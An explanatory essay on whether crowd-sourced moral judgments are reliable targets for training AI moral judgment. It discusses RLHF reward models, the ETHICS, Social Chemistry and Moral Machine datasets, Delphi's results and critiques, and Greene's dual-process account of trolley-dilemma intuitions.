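# Are crowd-sourced human moral judgments reliable training targets for AI moral judgment?

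## How people's moral judgments become training targets

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their moral judgment both from the ordinary text they use to learn language and from moral answers that researchers and companies deliberately collect, usually from paid online workers or volunteers. A moral answer collected from many people as data is a *crowd judgment*. It becomes a *training target* when developers adjust a model to produce it or to give it a high score. Whether crowd judgments are good training targets depends partly on how good people's moral answers are and partly on what happens to those answers before they reach a model.

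### A broken promise becomes a label

Suppose a researcher shows five online workers the sentence "I promised to drive my sister to the airport, but I was tired, so I stayed in bed" and asks each of them whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Four click "wrong" and the fifth clicks "not wrong", maybe because she pictures a sister who can easily afford a taxi, but the form has no place to explain this. The researcher then stores only the sentence and the majority answer, "wrong". Each of the five workers' answers was a *case judgment*, a person's own verdict on a described situation.

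The stored line is then used in supervised training, in which a model is shown many inputs with their intended answers and corrected after each batch. The model starts out as a network that has already learned the patterns of language. It takes in the airport sentence and outputs a probability, say 0.6, that the label is "wrong". A loss function measures how far this falls short, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability on the stored label, so 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.51 and 0.9 would give only 0.11. An algorithm calculates which way to move each of the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly in that direction. After thousands of such cases, the model will tend to put a high probability on "wrong" for broken promises that never appeared in the data. The loss depends only on the probability given to the stored label, so if four workers had clicked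 "not wrong", the same procedure would have pushed the model toward that answer.

### Ratings of a model's own replies

Chat assistants also learn from a different sort of judgment, the *answer rating*, which is a person's rating or ranking of replies that a model has written. Developers use answer ratings in *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The classic description is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example replies for the system to imitate and then ranked replies that the system had produced.

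Suppose a user wants help writing a text message to his sister that gets him out of an airport run. A contractor has to rank three replies: a charming lie about a flat tyre, an honest apology, and a short lecture on keeping one's word. Besides ethics, the ranking depends on tone, length and whether the reply does what the user asked. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. So a contractor could in good conscience rank the lie first while thinking that the user shouldn't lie to his sister. Her moral view still affects the data, but nobody asked her for it directly.

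The rankings train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Contractors ranked between four and nine replies per prompt, which gives between six and 36 pairs. For every pair, training lowers −log σ(*r*(*x*, preferred reply) − *r*(*x*, rejected reply)), where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a contractor prefers the leading reply. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Contractors do not rate each new reply, so the assistant's target is now a fallible prediction of what a contractor would have preferred. Reward models in the study picked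 the preferred reply 72.4% of the time for contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 69.6% for other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Judgments about cases and ratings of answers can therefore fail in different ways. If the order of questions changes people's verdicts on trolley cases, we would still need a further argument to show that it also distorts how they rank three text messages. And a rater's fondness for long or flattering replies could distort her ratings of answers without changing her view of promises.

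### Three collections

Three collections from 2018 to 2020 recur in the debate, and it helps to know what each one asked people to do.

The Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each fatal to somebody, and asked them to click the one they preferred. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old; young characters had a chance of survival 49 percentage points higher than elderly ones. The preference for the young was considerably weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries.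 The visitors were self-selected, and the team warned policymakers not to take the data as the final word on what societies want. The team wrote for carmakers and regulators, and the experiment didn't produce a general moral adviser.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) took 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a corpus of everyday stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Workers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" in response, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." One situation could prompt conflicting rules, perhaps that it's bad to let family down and that it's okay to rest when you are exhausted. Other workers then annotated the rules. When marking how good or bad an action was, they had to record the judgment already in the rule, whether or not they shared it. They could express their own doubts only through another question, which asked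 what portion of people would probably agree. Much of the collection therefore consists of people's predictions about other people. These predictions came from 137 workers, 89% of them white, and almost all had lived in the United States for ten years or more.

The ETHICS dataset is closest to the airport example. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gathered more than 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, workers wrote short first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which he does not. Five other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the team kept only those with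 at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The team avoided mercy killing, capital punishment and moral dilemmas generally, which keeps the labels clean but leaves out most of what people argue about. In the well-being part, workers ranked situations by how pleasant they were, and the team trained models on those rankings with the same formula that reward models use. Case judgments and answer ratings can therefore share the same mathematics, and the difference between them is the question people were asked.

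Hendrycks and colleagues described ETHICS as a way to measure a model's ethical knowledge, but too small to teach that knowledge. It was used for training anyway. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the developers of Delphi, a model that judges everyday situations, merged ETHICS and Social Chemistry with other datasets to train it.

This work is now dated, but researchers still draw on it. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reused the 400 Social Chemistry rules that 50 workers each had labelled. The public dataset lacks the workers' demographic details, so the researchers had to ask its creators for them. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* includes only recent stories, to match recent norms, which implies that moral labels can go out of date. OpenAI's figures describe one company's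 contractors in 2022, and it would be a mistake to apply them to the people or methods behind a model released in 2026.

### What "reliable" can mean

Crowd judgments can be reliable in three senses. They are *stable* if the same worker, asked about the airport promise again a month later, gives the same answer. They are *predictive* if the label "wrong" matches what some population would say if a researcher asked everyone in it. They are *right* if the narrator did in fact do wrong by staying in bed.

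One of these can easily hold without another. A person can give the same answer for forty years and disagree with everyone she knows, and a label can perfectly predict a population's verdict even when that verdict is unjust. Visitors to the Moral Machine were somewhat more willing to save executives than homeless people. A model that copied this preference would help predict their answers, but Awad and colleagues said explicitly that policymakers need not follow the public on it.

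Most published scores for moral models measure only how well the models predict people's labels. RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, scored 90.4% on the ordinary test of commonsense morality in ETHICS, which means its outputs matched the workers' labels in that share of cases. If the crowd is wrong about something, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Holding back some cases for the test doesn't help, since their labels come from the same kind of people. Describing a match as "correct" hides this problem a little. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can machines learn morality?* that Delphi gave the "correct" judgment 92.8% of the time, but elsewhere in the paper they declined to endorse any particular label as correct.

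Even as a prediction of people's judgments, a score holds only for the population that supplied the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking workers in India relabel the short commonsense cases, and their majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. That agreement is high, but the cases were chosen to be uncontroversial. The team suspected that much of the remaining disagreement came from idioms and misunderstandings, and less from culture.

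Agreement between people is some evidence that their judgments are stable. If workers were answering at random from one day to the next, four out of five of them would not keep reaching the same verdict. But all five could change their answers together when the wording changes and still agree with one another, so measuring stability properly requires going back to the same people. The Moral Machine doesn't allow that test for identical cases, because it drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

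### Error without an agreed moral theory

It is hard to establish whether a moral answer is right, because calling it an error seems to require a correct moral theory to compare it with, and philosophers have not settled on one. As a working definition, a moral answer is an error if it changes with a feature that the judge herself calls irrelevant, or if it contradicts her own considered view. These two tests are weaker than comparison with a correct theory, but they don't require one.

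Suppose a worker condemns the airport narrator when his sister is named Lauren and excuses him when she is named Ruth, but also says that names can't matter. At least one of her two answers is then mistaken by her own standards, whatever the truth about promises. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same inconsistency in a model, using an uglier scenario in which the narrator advises a woman to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". The model put the probability that this was clearly wrong at 55% for Lauren and 46% for Ruth. With a model, the people who build and use it have to decide which features are irrelevant. Changing the name can then expose an error, but it doesn't show which probability is better, and a reader may well think both are far too low.

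A considered view is the verdict a person holds after she has had time to think, learned the relevant facts, and checked it against her other verdicts and her principles. The philosopher John Rawls called this back-and-forth "reflective equilibrium". As Jiang and colleagues describe it, people sometimes revise theory to fit common sense, and sometimes give up a widely held belief because it fails the requirements of justice. If the fifth worker thinks it over and decides that the taxi money was irrelevant, her click was an error by this standard.

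Someone who consistently applies a cruel rule, and still endorses it after long thought, passes both tests. Reflection can also make a view worse, since people can talk themselves into bad conclusions. Judges disagree, too, about which features of a case are relevant. Some hold on reflection that causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal harm, while others regard the difference as a quirk of psychology, so the same pair of answers may reflect a principle in one person and an error in another. It can also be hard to identify who made an error. When researchers give each version of a case to a different group and compare the averages, a gap proves that the irrelevant feature affected some people's answers, but they can't tell whose.

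### The views and what divides them

Some argue that pooled everyday moral judgments are the best training material available. They reason that people have not agreed on general moral principles and that scientists should not choose principles for everyone else, so a model should learn from examples that many people have judged.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene gives a reason for doubt. In his dual-process account, people have fast automatic responses, called *moral intuitions*, and slow deliberate reasoning. The intuitions deserve less trust on *unfamiliar problems*, which are those that evolution, culture and personal experience have not adequately prepared us for. On this account, a worker's answer about the airport promise would be trustworthy, but her answer about, say, the rights of digital minds might be worth very little.

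Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies "fast and frugal" decision-making, starts from *heuristics*, simple rules of judgment that ignore some of the available information. He holds that a heuristic can work well, sometimes better than elaborate reasoning, when it fits the environment in which people use it. On this view, some of what looks like bias in a questionnaire comes from a sound rule that the experimenter has removed from its usual environment. Others would rather replace crowd judgments as the training target with written principles, people's reasons, or expert judgment.

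Much of the disagreement is about facts. Do people's moral answers change with the wording, the order of questions or the day? When they do, is the cause *random error*, which differs from person to person and shrinks in an average, or *shared bias*, which pushes most people in the same direction and remains after averaging? Do models that learn from people repeat their mistakes, and do they add mistakes that no crowd would make? How much of what psychologists have learned about case judgments also applies to answer ratings, where the moral question is mixed with many other considerations?

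## The case for training on crowd judgments

A developer who wants a model to handle the airport promise sensibly could write a rule about promises, hire an ethicist, or collect the verdicts of thousands of ordinary people. Two well-known projects, the Delphi model and a voting system for self-driving cars, took the last option. Their researchers argued that crowds are the best starting point available, without claiming that crowds are always right about ethics.

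### Why ask many people?

Philosophers have disagreed about moral principles for centuries, while a computer needs an exact specification of what to do. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) called this arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They proposed to get around it "by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas", and left room to add true principles later if anyone finds them. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, add that their method works whatever morality turns out to be. If there are objective moral truths, combining many judgments may come close to them, as the average of many guesses comes close to the number of marbles in a jar, and if morality is a human construction, it is made from people's judgments anyway. The marble comparison only works if people's errors differ enough to cancel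 out, and the Delphi team doesn't show that moral errors do.

Another argument for training on crowd judgments is that ordinary norms are too numerous, and have too many exceptions, to list in advance. Ignoring a friend's phone call is rude, but not if the two of you have just had a fight. Mowing the lawn at night is inconsiderate, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. General principles also often conflict. For example, "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" breaks one rule and obeys another. Jiang and colleagues compare the search for moral rules to early attempts to write down intelligence as logical formulas, which proved brittle, whereas modern AI learns from examples. In their preprint, they also claimed that AI, unlike people, cannot follow abstract directives. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), claims only that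 applying abstract rules in complex situations is challenging for AI. This change weakens the case for crowd judgments, because a model that can apply a written principle needs fewer examples, though someone must still judge which principle gives way when two conflict.

People who will live with a system's decisions arguably have a claim to shape it. The Delphi team argues more modestly that choosing moral principles for a machine is "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". The team therefore wants researchers to keep their own values out as far as they can, though it admits that some value-laden choices are unavoidable. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives an example from research on the Moral Machine data, where leaving race and ethnicity out of a model is itself an ethical choice. It's probably a good choice, but it was made by the modellers rather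 than the crowd.

Even if the researchers were neutral, that would not give the people who happened to answer any authority over everyone else. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, Delphi's judgments came mainly from educated white workers in the United States, so a user in Lagos had no say. If the reason for asking a crowd is legitimacy, the crowd should be the people affected, and recruiting through a labour platform doesn't guarantee that.

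Training on crowd judgments can work only if people's answers are reasonably consistent. The close match between Indian and American labels in ETHICS suggests that they are on simple everyday cases. The journal version also cites comparative law, anthropology and psychology as evidence that societies' moral systems overlap. It cites work by the philosopher Joshua Knobe as well, who found intuitions about philosophical cases surprisingly stable across demographic groups, though other philosophers have disputed his reading.

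### Building Delphi

The idea behind Delphi goes back to John Rawls. In 1951, he suggested that a philosopher could collect many people's verdicts on many cases, look for patterns in them and state those patterns as principles. Nobody could have done this on a large scale at the time. Jiang and colleagues collected verdicts as Rawls suggested but trained a neural network to find the patterns, so the result is a predictor of verdicts rather than a list of principles.

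The Commonsense Norm Bank is a training set of about 1.67 million examples drawn from existing datasets. Most came from Social Chemistry, and some from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS. It also includes Moral Stories, in which workers wrote a moral and an immoral course of action for the same situation, and social media posts that workers had annotated for offensiveness. The rest is a small set of paired comparisons.

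The bank's 1.67 million examples represent far fewer independent judgments, because the team used templates to turn each item into several examples. The rule about running a blender at 5am could become the bare action, the same action as a question, and versions with the original situation attached. The team also turned rules into statements to accept or reject, and flipped the verdict to create false ones, such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", that Delphi had to learn to reject. By the preprint's counts, about 1.45 million examples, or 87%, come from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb. For the open-ended Social Chemistry examples, the good-or-bad label also comes from the question that didn't ask for workers' own views.

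The team started from Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on questions about everyday common sense, and trained it further on the Norm Bank to produce Delphi. Given a situation, Delphi returned one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", it returned agreement or disagreement and a short phrase such as "no, women can".

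### What the 92.8% measures

Delphi's headline score is 92.8%, against 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020. The two numbers measure different things. The journal version describes 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi matched workers' labels, but the detailed results in the preprint don't quite support this. There, 92.8% is the average of 91.2% and 94.3%, the shares of Delphi's answers that workers found plausible on open-ended and yes–no questions. Three workers rated each answer, and the majority decided. Accepting "it's rude" as plausible is easier than reaching the same verdict independently. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of 52.3% and 68.1%, the results of two automatic comparisons with the stored labels.

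Jiang and colleagues also report scores that can be compared directly:

| Measure | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches stored label, open-ended, three classes | 80.4% | 41.7% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Matches stored label, open-ended, two classes | 93.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Matches stored label, yes–no | 98.0% | 68.1% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
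| Workers find the phrase plausible, open-ended | 91.2% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Workers find the phrase plausible, yes–no | 94.3% | – | 81.6% | – |

Delphi has the highest score in every row. On stored labels, its lead over GPT-3 without examples is larger than in the headline result, but on workers' ratings it leads GPT-3 with 30 examples by only about ten points. The two-class score merges "good" with "discretionary" because the line between them is unclear for actions like eating apples. With all three classes, Delphi disagrees with the stored label about a fifth of the time, mostly because it confuses "good" with "discretionary".

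With two classes, GPT-3, given no examples, did worse on the open-ended questions than a program that always gives the same answer, and with three classes, barely better. A model trained on much of the internet is unlikely to have learned almost nothing about right and wrong, so the method of questioning probably failed.

The journal version adds two newer OpenAI models, both tested without examples. GPT-3.5 scored 79.4%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5%. GPT-3 had scored 82.8% with 30 examples, so some of the score seems to reflect familiarity with the Norm Bank's style of answer. The comparison stops at GPT-4, so we can't tell from it whether an assistant released in 2026 would benefit from a special moral dataset.

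The team also varied the training data. A smaller model trained on 0.1% of it, roughly 1,400 examples, scored 86.9%, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of it. The base model had apparently learned most of the relevant norms from ordinary text, which weakens the argument that developers need a huge collection of judgments to cover them. Variety mattered more than volume, since a mixed set that included situations with added context gave 89.7%, while a set of bare actions seven times larger gave 87.1%.

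To test Delphi on new situations, the researchers wrote 259, starting with a simple action and changing the context step by step. Delphi scored 88.7%, while GPT-3 scored 75.4% at best. Delphi judged killing a bear "wrong", killing it to save a child "okay", and killing it to please a child "wrong". Jiang and colleagues report that added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, although the size of the shift matched in only 74.5% of cases. This is good evidence that a model trained on crowd judgments can do more than memorise verdicts. However, the researchers chose the contexts themselves, and the public soon found harder ones.

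### Failures, and a hybrid with rules

Delphi's public demo, which received more than four million queries, rated "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as "okay". It rated practising drums as fine at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and torturing a cat as acceptable if others didn't see it. Presumably no crowd worker had endorsed such judgments. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean, and that error is easier to trace to an American crowd.

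The team then combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing sentences like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with 6.1% for socioeconomic groups, such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall disagreement rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from treating the sentences as descriptions of how the world treats poor people, who are sometimes denied these rights.

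Jiang and colleagues concede that a model trained only on crowd judgments will absorb prejudices that the crowd shares. They tried two remedies in the spirit of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. One was Delphi+, for which the researchers selected about 78,000 queries from the demo to fill gaps, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid crowd workers to correct the answers. Disagreement with the human-rights sentences fell from 1.3% to 0.7%.

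The other remedy, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. It splits a query into parts, generates paraphrases and collects Delphi's verdict on each. A separate common-sense model predicts likely consequences, and the system checks these against ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and causing pain. For "mass genocide for greater good", the system produces a positive verdict on achieving a greater good and negative verdicts on genocide and killing.

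The system then looks for the best consistent set of verdicts. Each verdict *i* has a weight *wᵢ* and a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the system keeps the verdict and 0 if it drops it. The system maximises Σ*wᵢxᵢ* + Σ*xᵢⱼ*, where *xᵢⱼ* adds one point for each contradictory pair from which the system drops at least one verdict. Delphi's verdicts on the full query and its paraphrases have a weight of three, and all other verdicts have a weight of one. A majority vote among the remaining verdicts decides the answer, which is negative for the genocide query.

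Delphi-Hybrid, which adds rules to Delphi, was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demo but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases. Five workers decided the correct answers to the difficult queries by majority vote, so this experiment shows that rules can help a model match a crowd, but not whether they would help where the crowd is wrong.

### Letting models of voters vote

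Noothigattu and colleagues wanted each participant to have something closer to a vote. Their system would decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when no technical solution or legal rule settles the matter. They used 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, or about 14 per visitor.

The system learns a model of each voter from these comparisons. Every possible outcome *a* gets a score μ(*a*), a weighted sum of features such as the number of victims, their ages and their species. The voter's liking for an outcome is normally distributed around its score, with a variance of ½. The probability that she prefers *a* to *b* is Φ(μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, there is an 84% chance that she prefers *a*. This is close to the formula for reward models, except that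 each voter has her own model.

The system next merges the individual models into one that roughly captures everybody's preferences. When the car faces a new dilemma, the merged model predicts how the voters would rank the outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner. Different voting rules often pick different winners, because one may count only first places while another gives points for every position. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, the outcome with the highest merged score is always among the winners for any rule that treats all voters and all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support. The car can therefore choose the outcome with the highest score without simulating a vote.

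That convenience comes from putting everyone on one scale. Suppose a third of voters always save the child and the rest only count lives. The merged model represents both groups with one set of scores and uses it to decide each dilemma, without tallying how each voter would choose. The resulting compromise may be a view that hardly anyone holds.

It is also unclear whether the visitors agreed to this use of their answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad had described the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his co-authors also helped write the proposal to automate decisions with its data. Noothigattu and colleagues are open about this change of purpose. They argue that society needs some approximation to the ethical truth. That is a reason to consult people, but not much of a reason to treat 1.3 million self-selected website visitors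 as representative of society.

### The objections of Talat and colleagues

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should not build such models, however accurate they become. The paper examines Delphi's first version, but most of its objections apply to any model that learns moral verdicts from short texts.

They note that some of the labels aren't moral judgments. Delphi's output for "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "it's bad", which is health advice. Jiang and colleagues justify their broad collection by citing psychologists and philosophers who see no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That is a reason to include judgments about blenders and table manners, but hardly ones about allergies. Including such labels does little harm in a filter that stops a chatbot from suggesting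 something dangerous, but it weakens any claim that the model has learned ethics in particular.

Talat and colleagues also object that a line of text leaves out too much. "Stealing money if you are bored" omits who is stealing and from whom, and they cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The Norm Bank does attach situations and intentions to many actions, and Delphi handled some added context well. But a worker can only judge the details that the writer thought to include, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. I think the objection applies only to confident verdicts on sparse descriptions, whether a person or a model gives them.

 

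Their main objection is that Delphi turns description into prescription. Its makers say it describes people's moral beliefs, but it outputs "it's wrong" without mentioning who thinks so. Jiang and colleagues reply that opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey also report moral beliefs without endorsing them, and that treating Delphi's answers as binding would take further arguments, which they don't offer. This reply works for a model used only to predict survey answers, but not for a training target. The Delphi team used the model to steer a story generator towards sentences it rated more acceptable, which made the majority's view the standard for another system's behaviour, and a developer who does this needs those further arguments.

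Conflict among crowd judgments is not a reason to discard them. Jiang and colleagues rightly point out that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting intuitions and works towards consistency, though they admit that Delphi doesn't do this. The critics are therefore less convincing when they say that conflicting judgments cannot yield a coherent ethical system.

The two sides also disagree about averages. Talat and colleagues describe a contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to an ox's true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because a moral question has no true answer to check the average against. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could reject that argument, but Talat and colleagues' example of prejudice against Roma people in Europe doesn't depend on it. Where most people share a prejudice, a majority label will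 contain it, and the people it targets cannot argue with the model. They call this "populism without democracy". Jiang and colleagues respond that people, not algorithms, should decide how to use such a system. That doesn't settle who is responsible for its judgments once a company has built them into a product.

As an alternative, Talat and colleagues suggest treating AI like a seat belt, which makes people safer without understanding ethics. That may suit a braking system, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. A user who asks whether he should tell his sister the truth will get some reply, and even a polite refusal is a response the developer trained the model to give.

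## The case that moral intuitions fail on unfamiliar problems

A worker who labels the airport promise has kept and broken promises herself and seen how people react, but she has no comparable experience of deciding whom a driverless car should hit. Joshua Greene thinks that how far we trust a quick moral judgment should depend on this difference. He combines a theory of how people reach moral verdicts with a rule about when to rely on them, and critics have weakened the theory more than the rule. The rule matters more to a developer because, under it, crowd judgments would be good training targets for some kinds of cases and poor ones for others.

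### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the *switch* dilemma, you can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept flipping the switch but refuse to push the man, although both acts kill one person to save five.

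Greene explains the difference with two processes. An automatic process produces a quick feeling of alarm at certain actions, such as shoving someone to his death. In the controlled process, a person consciously works out what each option would lead to, which favours saving the five in both dilemmas. Flipping a switch causes little alarm, so people usually decide by the number of lives saved, but pushing a man causes a lot, and most people go along with that feeling. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, compares the automatic process to a camera's preset modes, which are efficient but inflexible, and controlled reasoning to its manual mode, which can handle almost anything but takes effort and leaves more room for mistakes. He adds that a person can override her horror at pushing the man but can't make it disappear.

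Philosophers call a judgment *consequentialist* if it depends only on outcomes, and *deontological* if it rests on duties, rights or rules. In the trolley cases, saving the five is the consequentialist answer and refusing to kill the one is the deontological answer. Greene's theory links consequentialist judgments to controlled reasoning and deontological ones to automatic emotion.

### What the experiments found

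Greene and his colleagues first looked for the two processes with brain scanners. In 2001 they scanned two groups of nine people, who each judged 60 dilemmas, and in 2004 they reported on 41 people. The main result, according to Dale and Gawronski's *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (2022), was that people who gave greater-good answers showed more activity in regions that Greene's team associated with abstract reasoning and control, while people who gave rule-based answers showed more in regions the team associated with emotion.

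The brain regions don't divide as neatly as the theory requires. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reviews the six regions in Greene's emotional network and finds only one, the posterior cingulate cortex, that researchers associate solely with emotion. Greene's team had also found that region active during greater-good judgments. They suggested that it might supply motivation in those judgments, but admitted they had no evidence for this.

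A second line of evidence comes from *cognitive load*, a distracting task that occupies working memory. In a 2008 experiment by Greene's group, 82 people judged dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a moving stream. The distraction slowed greater-good answers by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow rule-based answers. It barely changed how many people gave each answer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that greater-good answers depend more on controlled thought, but it gives no reason to expect distracted people to reach different verdicts.

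The third experiment, from 2009, is the most relevant to the quality of labels. Greene's group varied how the agent makes the man fall from the footbridge. About 31% of people approved of pushing him by hand, and 33% approved of pushing him with a pole. When the agent could drop him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, approval rose to 63% if the switch was far away and 59% if it was close by. Touch and distance made little difference, but *personal force* mattered. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) explains personal force as the agent's muscles acting directly on the victim.

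Hardly anyone would say that a killing is worse because the killer used muscle power. If people's verdicts change with it anyway, some of those verdicts are errors by the judges' own standards, but the experiment can't show which ones. Dale and Gawronski point out that people may be oversensitive to the push or undersensitive to a death caused by a switch, and Greene has acknowledged both possibilities. A fault in trolley judgments also doesn't show that rule-based judgments about promises or shoplifting share it. Berker (2009), in *The normative insignificance of neuroscience*, had already objected that brain scans add nothing to this kind of argument. The conclusion depends on the claim that personal force is morally irrelevant, which brain scans can't establish.

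### The No Cognitive Miracles Principle

Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, begins by asking how an automatic response could come to be any good.

1. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. The experience can come from our ancestors through genes, as with a fear of snakes. It can come from our culture, as with a fear of guns in someone whom no gun has ever harmed, or from our own lives, as when a child touches a hot stove.
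2. On an unfamiliar problem, by definition, all of this experience together is inadequate.
3. It would therefore be "a cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts about unfamiliar problems were reliably good. On such problems, we should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious, controlled reasoning.

The third step is the *No Cognitive Miracles Principle*. Greene needs two more premises to get from this principle to a preference for consequentialism. The first is that many important moral problems, including climate change, global terrorism and global poverty, are unfamiliar. The second is the psychological theory that rule-based answers come mainly from automatic emotion and greater-good answers mainly from reasoning. Together with the principle, they imply that we should give more weight to greater-good judgments on these problems. Sunstein, in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*,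 finds the same research consistent with a milder claim, that rule-based moral thinking generally works well but sometimes leads to mistakes.

A developer can accept the principle without the extra premises. She can doubt a crowd's quick verdict on the rights of digital minds if she believes that nothing in the workers' experience could have made it reliable. She doesn't also have to believe that emotion produced the verdict or that only the greater good matters.

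### Fast answers that favour the greater good

*The intuitive greater good* (Bago and De Neys, 2018) tested whether people reach the greater-good answer to a moral dilemma by correcting a rule-based first impulse. Participants answered each dilemma twice. They gave the first answer under time pressure while holding a visual pattern in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate, and the second with as much time as they liked. In most cases where the final answer favoured the greater good, the first answer had favoured it too. Bago and De Neys concluded that people often have both a rule-based and a greater-good intuition from the start, and that one is stronger than the other.

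Trolley problems are now well known, so some participants may have worked out their view years earlier, in which case a fast answer would not be a raw intuition. Even so, Greene has accepted that his theory needs revision. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenged the basic assumptions of dual-process models across psychology, and Greene replied in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the case was compelling as far as speed goes. He still holds that emotional and rational processes conflict in these dilemmas. He bases this mainly on studies of patients with brain damage, in which those whose injuries blunt their emotions are more likely to approve of pushing the man.

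Response times are therefore a poor way to sort training labels. A developer who threw out every answer given in under five seconds would lose many greater-good answers along with the rule-based ones, and would have no guarantee that the slower answers were better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against treating deliberate thinking as correct by definition. If both answers to the footbridge case can be intuitions, the No Cognitive Miracles Principle also no longer favours one over the other, and instead implies that we should be wary of both until somebody has given reasons.

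### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues found a different problem with how the dilemmas measure people's views. In a standard trolley case, the greater-good answer always means acting and the rule-based answer always means not acting. Dale and Gawronski illustrate this with two people who both approve of pulling the lever. One approves only if it will save five lives, while the other would approve even if it saved just one person and killed another. Only the first person cares about the outcome, but both answers count as utilitarian in the standard dilemma.

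Gawronski's model separates the possibilities by using four versions of a dilemma. In two of them a moral norm forbids an action, and in the other two a norm demands it. Within each pair, the benefits of acting outweigh the costs in one version and fall short of them in the other. From the pattern of answers, the model estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: *C*, sensitivity to consequences; *N*, sensitivity to norms; and *I*, a general preference for inaction. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, as in the trolley cases, the probability of choosing to act is

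*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

One can read this as a series of chances. With probability *C*, the person decides by the consequences, which here favour acting. Otherwise, with probability *N*, she follows the norm, which forbids the action. If she does neither, she acts unless her general reluctance stops her, which happens with probability *I*. Suppose *C* is 0.3, *N* is 0.4 and *I* is 0.5. The formula then predicts that 51% will choose to act. If *I* alone rises to 0.7, the figure falls to about 43%. A researcher who had only the standard dilemma might conclude that people cared less about the five lives, when they had only become more reluctant to act.

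In two experiments by Gawronski's group, participants distracted by a cognitive load were less willing to accept harmful actions for the greater good. They were as sensitive to consequences as undistracted participants, but had a stronger preference for inaction. In two further experiments, the group made the harm more personal. According to Greene's theory, this should strengthen the emotional response behind rule-based answers, but it increased the preference for inaction and reduced sensitivity to norms.

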